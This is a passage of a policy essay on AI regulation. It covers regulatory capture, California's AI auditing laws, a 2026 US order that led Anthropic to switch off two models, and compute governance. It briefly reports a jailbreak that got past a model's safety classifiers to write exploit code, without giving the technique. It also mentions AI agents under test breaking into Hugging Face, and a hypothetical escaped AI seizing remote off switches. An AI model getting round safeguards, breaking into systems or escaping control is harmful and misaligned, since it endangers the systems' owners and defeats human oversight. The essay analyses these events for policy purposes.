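The study is better evidence about expectations than about outcomes. Seventeen interviews are too few to measure how common capture is, and showing the experts a list of mechanisms may have prompted them to recognise more. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts had no Western licensing office to judge. But they knew the people involved and had little reason to understate industry's ambitions. Most of them worried about weak rules,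 which counts against the view that companies mainly want strict ones.

The lobbying records are consistent with either account. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry representatives also attended 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. These figures measure effort and access but not what companies wanted, and a company may lobby for a rule, against it or for an exemption.

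Campaign money is a better guide to whether AI companies want stricter or weaker rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, which favours more regulation of frontier models, announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. At those dates, more money backed weaker rules. But AI money funded both campaigns, so a law's critics can point to a self-interested company whether or not it passes.

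### The critics and what they stand to gain

Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, popularised the capture argument in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which refers to two groups that wanted restrictions on alcohol sales, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

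The phrase describes a real pattern, but it also applies to opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that a licence might burden, including Mistral, and has promised to fund candidates who share its views. Investors in open models profit from the efforts of people who sincerely value open research. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the tactic of alleging regulatory capture to block regulation. The tactic works especially well on people who already distrust large companies. Wei and colleagues similarly doubted that some self-serving accusations were sincere.

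Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had less money at stake. In 2023 they argued that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model, and a licensing office would need increasingly intrusive powers to stop them all. Licensing would also concentrate the market, so many products would depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would appear in every product built on it. This could happen even if the office were honest and set a high standard.

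Neel Guha and other researchers, many of them at Stanford, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found a mismatch between what each could do and what its supporters wanted it to do. A regulator can't fairly refuse a licence without an agreed test of whether a model is too dangerous, and such tests were scarce. If the standard is vague, officials have to use their own judgment, which lobbyists can try to influence.

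Academics have interests too, since many rely on companies for funding and computing power. But the arguments of Kapoor, Narayanan and Guha do not depend on anyone's motives. Neither does the case for licensing, because unexpected abilities in models would be a problem even if Altman did want a cartel.

### A threshold that aged quickly

The simplest way to address the worry about small firms is to exempt them. In the example above, a rule that applied only to developers with budgets over $100 million would cost the $10 million developer nothing. A developer just over that threshold would pay $2 million in fixed costs, or about 2% of its budget, compared with 20% for the smaller developer without the exemption.

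California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and existing models that a developer had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning (training further for a new purpose). Developers would have had to test these models for safety before release, and would have been liable if they took too little care. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

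Buterin disagreed with opponents who called SB 1047 a threat to open source, because its thresholds were so high that even Llama 3, a leading open-weight model from Meta, probably fell below them. He objected that the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation". In machine learning, an overfitted model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. He thinks most regulation has this fault. Besides DeepSeek's cheap training run, he pointed to OpenAI's o1, one of a new kind of model that does more of its computing while it answers a question. A rule based only on training costs does not count that computing.

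The DeepSeek figure covers the final training run but not the research and experiments before it. SB 1047 also measured the cost of the computing used in training, so the comparison is fair for the purpose of the bill. A model could perform nearly as well as the leading models and still fall far below the bill's cost threshold.

An outdated threshold binds the companies that spend the most and exempts those that have found a cheaper method. In that respect it is the opposite of capture, which favours incumbents. Lowering the threshold to cover DeepSeek would also cover the small developers it was supposed to spare. Once dangerous models are cheap to train, no single cost figure can exempt every small developer and still cover every dangerous model. How soon that will happen depends on how quickly computing needs fall.

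California's next law also tied its main duties to company size. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) reports that SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires major developers to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing risks and follow it. This revenue test spares start-ups, but it also spares a small company that trains a very capable model, at least until its revenue passes the threshold. The law does not require an outside audit, so the public has to rely on the company's own account and on employees willing to report problems.

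### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors could provide that check without a single office deciding who may release a model. As supporters often point out, several competing auditors would not form a chokepoint. Having several would also reduce the harm done by one auditor's mistake. But if companies choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor that fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient competitor.

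An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. For two years the regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

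Under the old arrangement, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was complying, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effects of random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model, so repeat measurements would catch less in AI. Still, the results show that having many auditors is not enough if each one depends on pleasing its clients.

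American lawmakers have mostly left that dependence in place:

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Position of small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | The developer | The developer | Exempt below the cost thresholds |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | No outside examiner | Does not apply | Exempt from the heaviest duties |
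| SB 813, California | Signed, September 2026 | The company, if it wants one, from a state-approved group | The company | No duty to hire an auditor |
| AB 1405, California | Signed, September 2026 | The company, from a state register | The company | No duty to hire an auditor |
| Executive Order 14409, federal | Signed, June 2026 | Federal agencies review models themselves | No private auditor | Voluntary for all developers |
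| White House Accord, federal | Signed, September 2026 | No binding rule | No binding rule | Only six large companies signed |

SB 813 changed a lot before it became law. The bill came from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). In the early version, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This version came closest to what the critics feared, because a developer could have gained legal protection from a private body that set its own requirements, and would have had an incentive to look for a lenient one.

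Legislators later dropped the legal protection and proposed a state commission. By mid-2026 the commission was to write two sets of standards for auditors to use, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and advanced standards would have identified developers that went well beyond it. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards, and made clear that no company had to undergo an audit. The Senate approved the amended bill six days later by 37 votes to none.

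The scheme that remains is voluntary, though *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first of its kind in the United States. By January 2028 a state agency must decide how to recognise "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. A company may pay an auditor at market rates but may not make the payment depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The auditor must also be free of the company's control. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

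The ban on payment by results closes the most obvious loophole, but a company can still hire a different auditor the next year, which was the main threat to honest auditing in Gujarat. Choosing engineers from rival companies is a sensible precaution against one firm dominating the working groups, although rivals may share an interest in easy standards.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed the bill. It argued that auditing methods were too immature for the state to approve auditors, and that approval could give unproven firms unearned credibility. Its other main concern was a clause that makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence when someone sues over harm caused by AI. The group thinks companies would feel pressure to buy audits in case they were sued.

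The first criticism is a good one, since a state-approved auditor with a poor test may be worse than no auditor if people trust the approval. But the group also wanted companies to rely on their own risk assessments, which are even less independent. Its opposition doesn't support the theory that large companies want oversight to shut out small ones, because these companies fought a voluntary scheme. The timing of the amendments also doesn't prove that lobbying caused them. The loss of the standards would count as capture only if it was also bad for the public, and people who think the standards were premature will disagree that it was.

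AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law to join a public register from January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone to audit a company where that person held a relevant job in the past year. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. The Omidyar Network (2026), the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, backed this bill together with SB 813. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405 at a hearing where a supporter compared AI auditors to financial auditors.

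The revolving-door rules became weaker as the bill advanced. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only forbids looking for or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating for one the day after finishing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

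Fixed costs may also favour large auditors. In 2025 the state agency estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through annual fees. If 50 auditors registered and shared the whole cost equally, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000. A global accounting firm could afford that, but a university laboratory might not be able to. The actual fees may be much lower, and the agency could set them by size. If fees are high and the same for every auditor, a law that spares small developers could still leave the auditing to a few large firms.

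Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires anyone to publish an AI auditor's report on a company. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited. Under either law, a company can keep findings it dislikes to itself unless another law or a court forces it to disclose them. SB 813 also requires annual reports from approved auditors, but these describe the auditors' methods, funding and governance, and may leave out trade secrets. In financial auditing, by contrast, readers of a company's accounts can see the auditor's opinion.

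A better design would keep several auditors but not let developers choose among them. The state could collect a fee from developers above a certain size, pay auditors at a fixed rate and assign them by public lottery. Developers would then gain nothing by looking for the most lenient auditor. Anyone could check that the lottery was fair, so the public would not have to trust an official to choose well. Officials would still decide which auditors could enter the lottery, so there would still be reason to lobby them.

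### Influence without a licence

The federal government has gone further than California in avoiding a licence. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, tells agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before a model reaches trusted partners, according to the security company Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence or permit. A government reviewer has an advantage over a private auditor because it does not need to win the developer's business. But because the tests are classified, outsiders have little way to judge whether the reviewer was too strict or too lenient. Agencies also kept their other legal powers, and ten days after the order they used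 export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

In September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it creates no barrier to entry for small companies, but the signatories can also ignore it.

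So far, American policy has produced little of what Stigler predicted. No federal office can refuse a newcomer a licence to build AI, and the California laws either put their heaviest burdens on large developers or burden nobody. The record better fits the other kind of capture, which most of the experts feared in 2024, in which companies keep rules weak. It does not prove that this happened, since legislators may have had good reasons to be cautious, and strict rules might have turned out badly.

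Defenders of regulation reply that companies influence policy whether or not a licensing office exists. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that AI companies' control over public debate and regulation threatens the rule of law. Several experts told Wei and colleagues that voluntary company policies already set the agenda for later laws. If companies write the standards, choose the auditors and decide whether to publish the results, they have much of what a captured regulator could give them, but not the power to exclude competitors. That difference is serious because legislators can later strengthen weak rules, while a company kept out of the market by a licensing requirement may no longer exist when the rule changes.

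The risk of capture is a reason to limit what a regulator can decide, more than to have no regulator. A duty to publish test results gives officials little to offer companies in return for favours, because they cannot grant or refuse anything. Compulsory audits give them more, and licences give them the most. Anderljung and colleagues were right to reserve licences for cases where the other tools fail, but they could not say how a government would recognise such a case. California won't supply much evidence on this soon. If its agency takes all the time that SB 813 allows, the first annual reports from approved auditors will arrive in 2029 at the earliest, and they need not disclose whether any developer has failed an audit.

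## What happens when one government or one company can switch off a model?

No federal law requires developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model, but on Friday 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic in a private letter. He barred the company from giving foreign nationals its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without his department's permission. By about ten that evening, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

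### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

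Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way around such safeguards) while testing Fable 5 and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury secretary. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

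The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's officials argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

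Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required a licence to transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as sending it to their countries (a "deemed export").

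Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026). He did not specify the military uses, give any details of the jailbreak or set an end date. The department did not publish the letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

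Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American address does not show whether a user is American. The order also covered Anthropic's many foreign employees.

The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. But a user of Fable 5 sends prompts and receives answers, never the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The department could reply that access leaks some of the technology, because a rival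 can train its own model on enough answers, a process called distillation. However, in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

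Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Farrell and Newman expected that a state would need laws permitting it to use a hub the way it wants. Here a disputed reading of the law was enough, because a company facing criminal penalties has to comply before it disputes that reading.

### From shutdown to restoration

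*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Britain and the European Union sought exemptions, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cites reports that Washington would not grant Britain's request. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council said the "kill switch" Europeans had feared was now real, and cited a precedent from October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order.

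Security researchers objected for a different reason. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. More than 80 people had signed it by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write a proof of concept, code showing that an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security teams write such code to decide which flaws to fix first. The signatories feared that developers would respond by removing abilities that defenders need, while Chinese developers kept them.

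Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had brought her in to assess the report, so she was not neutral, but she was one of the few outsiders who had seen the evidence. Anthropic later ran its own tests and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the proof of concept.

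On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter, and to its own foreign staff. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

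| Users | Model | 12 June | 26 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public, in any country | Fable 5 | Lost access | Still shut out | Access restored |
| American organisations on the list | Mythos 5 | Lost access | Allowed back | Allowed |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 | Lost access | Allowed back | Allowed |
| Foreign partners | Mythos 5 | Lost access | Still shut out | No licence needed, but Anthropic still consulting the government |

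According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

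Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. It would give designated officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, so they could test the model and its safeguards before release. It would also tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, give them some of its computing power for research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic had already trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

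These commitments are officially voluntary, like the June executive order on testing new models. But Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now know the department has tools to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026). A company that has lost its main product overnight will probably treat the next request as compulsory.

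The settlement also gave the government a better view of what users do, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch attacks, and it has now promised to report significant patterns of misuse to officials. This is much less intrusive than handing over customers' records, but it gives the government more information about users, whom it had begun by excluding.

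### One provider, several hosts

Customers could get Fable 5 from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, but all three hosts needed Anthropic's permission to serve it. Anthropic was therefore a single point of failure, and one letter to its chief executive was enough to cut off every customer.

Secrecy made the failure worse because outsiders could not check whether the government had misread Amazon's report, and other developers could not tell which abilities might bring them a similar letter. Kessler said the department based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, as the office responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The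 researchers may have reached that view only after the order, but publishing the department's evaluation would have let people compare the two accounts.

Anthropic could not block only foreign users, so an order about foreigners also shut out Americans. Nationality checks would have spared American users in June, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need them. But checks would make the next order easier to issue, because a government that can cut off foreigners without angering its own voters has less reason to hesitate. They would also require every user to identify themselves to the company.

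Substitutes reduced the harm. Anthropic's older models kept working, and customers could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. A hospital that used Fable 5 to summarise documents would have had a worse tool for 18 days and might have had to rewrite software built around the model. But organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical systems had no equal replacement.

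But the substitutes did not all protect against the same risk. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Switching from one American vendor to another therefore protects a customer if a company fails, but much less if the US government restricts access. A downloaded model gives more protection against the government, because nobody can switch off a copy running on the customer's own machines.

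The episode supports the charge of breakdown best of the four d/acc charges. The government knew about the release in advance and, according to a source close to Anthropic, did not object. Three days later it stopped the release over a finding that Anthropic says gave attackers nothing new. It also shut out many people whom its order did not cover.

The evidence for abuse is weaker. Lutnick used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to impose a worldwide restriction, and the administration had been fighting Anthropic over military contracts. But Sacks denied that the disputes were connected, according to Tom's Hardware. The request to OpenAI supports him, since a government that only wanted to punish Anthropic would have had no reason to restrict its main rival.

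Capture is possible but harder to show. Amazon had a stake in Anthropic's success, so it is hard to see how a shutdown would have benefited it. The aftermath is more concerning, because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks by what they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The criteria are sensible, but if officials adopt the scale, the companies with the most to lose from a strict reading will have written it. The exemption charge also has some support, since federal agencies got Mythos 5 back before foreign defenders did.

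### The case for the switch

The same facts can also support the case for chokepoints. Less than five hours after the letter arrived, Anthropic removed a model that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. If Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 attack power grids, that speed might have prevented a disaster. Developers cannot recall open weights once they have published them. The government also reversed its order in stages as it learned more, and finished in 18 days. Sacks said early on that the administration hoped to lift the control as soon as possible once the company fixed the problem, according to InfoQ (2026).

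Officials were worried about more than one jailbreak. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. For these officials, Amazon's report added to existing doubts about how carefully Anthropic controlled access to its models.

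This reading is right that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should have this power, provided it acts under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts. It remains uncertain whether the June shutdown made anyone safer. If an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, removing Fable 5 protected nobody from that technique. But if one more trick could have unlocked Mythos-level hacking in Fable 5, as officials feared, the shutdown allowed time to strengthen the safeguards. Testers had not found such a trick when Anthropic restored the model, but they were still looking.

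Lutnick could have acted just as quickly without secrecy. He could have sent the same letter that evening and published his reasons the following week, leaving out the details of the jailbreak. He could also have involved the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for ordinary export licences. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't require their approval. A single shipment abroad can therefore get more scrutiny than an order that took a product away from users worldwide. The quick reversal is reassuring, but this company had money, lawyers and experts who could fly to Washington over the weekend. A small developer might not have survived 18 days without its only product.

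### The dispute with the Department of War

Early in 2026, Anthropic had itself refused to allow the government some uses of its models. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted a new contract that let it use the models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions that would bar their use to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. When they could not agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

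The government also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business, according to Herrera and Nolan. The label kept the company's models out of the armed forces and stopped defence contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

The government was reasonably concerned about a supplier deciding which lawful military missions its product may support, especially if the supplier could cut off access during one. It saw Anthropic as an unelected gatekeeper. But instead of just buying from another company, it used a label meant for unsafe suppliers to penalize Anthropic for the contract terms it offered. This supports the charge of abuse more strongly than the June order does, because the contract dispute was public and the penalty followed directly from it.

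This case also supports the charge that governments exempt themselves from safety rules. Buterin expected them to exempt their armed forces from safety laws. Here the rule was Anthropic's own, and the government punished the company for not making an exception. Anthropic's position was weaker than it looked, because it could refuse to sign a contract but could not stop the military from using another developer's model for the same purposes.

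In the dispute, the government demanded fewer limits on its own use of a model, and then in the June order it demanded more limits on everyone else's. Both demands can be sincere, because a government that believes a technology is powerful has reason to want it for itself and keep it from others. Buterin worries about this pattern.

By September relations had improved. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick was asked whether he trusted Amodei and replied that the administration trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He may have meant the new security measures. Still, a gatekeeper that judges companies by whether they obey will struggle to persuade others that its decisions are based on the models themselves.

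### Companies as gatekeepers

A company can cut off another company's access to a model without any government involvement. Cursor, a program for writing code, lets users choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI in AI, bought Cursor in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

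The new owner was the reason for the decision, so Cursor's position resembled that of the foreign users in June, who were also excluded because of who they were. But OpenAI proposed a date 76 days away, which gave Cursor time to make other arrangements, while Anthropic had 90 minutes' warning. Programmers who preferred OpenAI's models could also get them directly from OpenAI.

The case is only weak evidence of abuse, because businesses do not normally agree to supply their rivals forever. It is better evidence of how vulnerable an intermediary is when its suppliers also compete with it. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model could lose access if it is bought by one of that company's competitors, and that risk may discourage some buyers.

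On 3 September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open weights, for $12.93 billion, and promised to keep it open. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and it would then also run the site where many people find models to use on them. It has a commercial reason to keep its promise, because free models help sell chips. But it also has a reason to give more prominence to models that run best on its hardware, and users might not notice if it did.

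The purchase creates an opportunity for abuse, but it does not by itself support any of the four charges. Evidence of abuse would be changes in how the site ranks models or in which ones it agrees to host. The charge of breakdown has firmer support, because AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Users can still do without a hub for open weights more easily than they can do without a company like Anthropic, because they can pass copies to one another and check them against the developer's digital signature, if there is one. American export rules also make an exception for software that is already widely available, according to Harvard Law Review. That exception would give a publisher of open weights a better defence than Anthropic had. A new model depends more on the hub, because users don't have copies yet. If Hugging Face refused to host it, its developer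 would have to find another site and persuade people to look there.

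## Why are chips called the most workable lever, and how long will that last?

The US government could cut off access to Fable 5, but not to a model that people had already downloaded. Supporters of compute governance therefore want to act earlier, on the chips that developers need to build a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for this. Five of its 19 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and not every author necessarily agreed with every claim.

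### Four properties of compute

Building a model takes compute, data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues ask which of these a government could realistically control. They compare them on whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its owner can exclude others from it, whether anyone can measure it, and how few suppliers provide it. They also rate the finished model:

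| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are the authors' judgements, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are concrete. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even without its cooling and storage. By one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Such sites need building permits and large power connections, and most are easy to find in satellite images. But the images do not show what the computers inside are doing, so a regulator would need reports from the owner, who would have to separate AI work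 from everything else customers run there.

Data and algorithms are harder to withhold than chips because copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Two people can't use the same processing power at once, as they can an algorithm, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. Governments can't control researchers as easily without violating their freedom to think and meet, and publication counts don't reliably show what a researcher could add to a project.

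Compute is simple to measure by comparison, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Data-centre AI chips are also distinctive and rare. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules limited to them would not affect phones, laptops or games consoles.

The authors compare chips with uranium, which is also hard to produce and useful for both good and harmful purposes. Inspectors have tracked uranium for decades, and few countries have built nuclear weapons. The authors admit the comparison is inexact, partly because a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium.

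Concentration is the property most likely to change. TSMC and ASML dominate their steps of chip production because catching up, though possible, would take competitors years and billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that refusing to sell chips to China gives it more reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, chips would still be easy to count, but the United States would lose much of its power to decide who gets them.

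A government could instead regulate how people use finished models, as it does with most products. Sastry and colleagues want that too, but think it would be inadequate for the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on few chips, so regulators would struggle to find every copy after the model was stolen or published. Some harms also don't depend on wide use, because a single copy could do great damage if it helped someone design a pathogen.

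### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues think compute could help governments see who is building powerful AI, influence who can build it, and enforce rules.

Cloud companies could report customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, and an international registry could record who owns each advanced chip. Most safety laws would depend on information like this, because a regulator can't penalise a developer for skipping tests on a model it doesn't know exists. Governments negotiating a treaty would also want it to check whether the other side was complying.

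A government could influence who builds what by giving cheap computing time to researchers working on defences, or to universities and countries that can't afford much. It could also speed up or slow down the whole field by changing the supply of chips, or pool chips in a joint international project.

A cloud company could help enforce the rules by refusing to rent more chips to a developer that failed a required audit. More drastic proposals include chips that would not start a very large training run until several parties approved it. Sastry and colleagues call that idea speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

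These tasks require different amounts of trust in officials. A registry can treat every owner alike. Allocating chips requires someone to decide which projects deserve them. Supporters of d/acc object to this discretion, even though they would welcome more money for defensive research. Enforcement can follow published rules, but officials can also use it selectively, and the harm to the excluded company is greater.

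### What its supporters warn about

Sastry and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" and say it could help authoritarian governments stay in power. Reports on customers' computing could reveal private information or trade secrets, and a central store of such reports would attract spies. Hackers, or an AI system that had escaped its operators' control, could use a remote off switch to shut down computing that people depend on. Companies might also try to capture the regulator. Sastry and colleagues also warn that, historically, centralised power has often led to the suppression of dissent and poor economic decisions.

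Requiring several parties to approve large training runs would make it harder for any one of them to act recklessly, but it would also let each of them veto research that might be valuable. The paper describes both effects and leaves open which is stronger.

In early 2024 they thought control over computation was still fairly widely distributed and that regulation would centralise it. Even then, this overstated how widely control was distributed, since five American companies already owned most of the world's AI compute. The alternative to public control of compute is therefore partly private control, although five competing companies are still less centralised than one government office.

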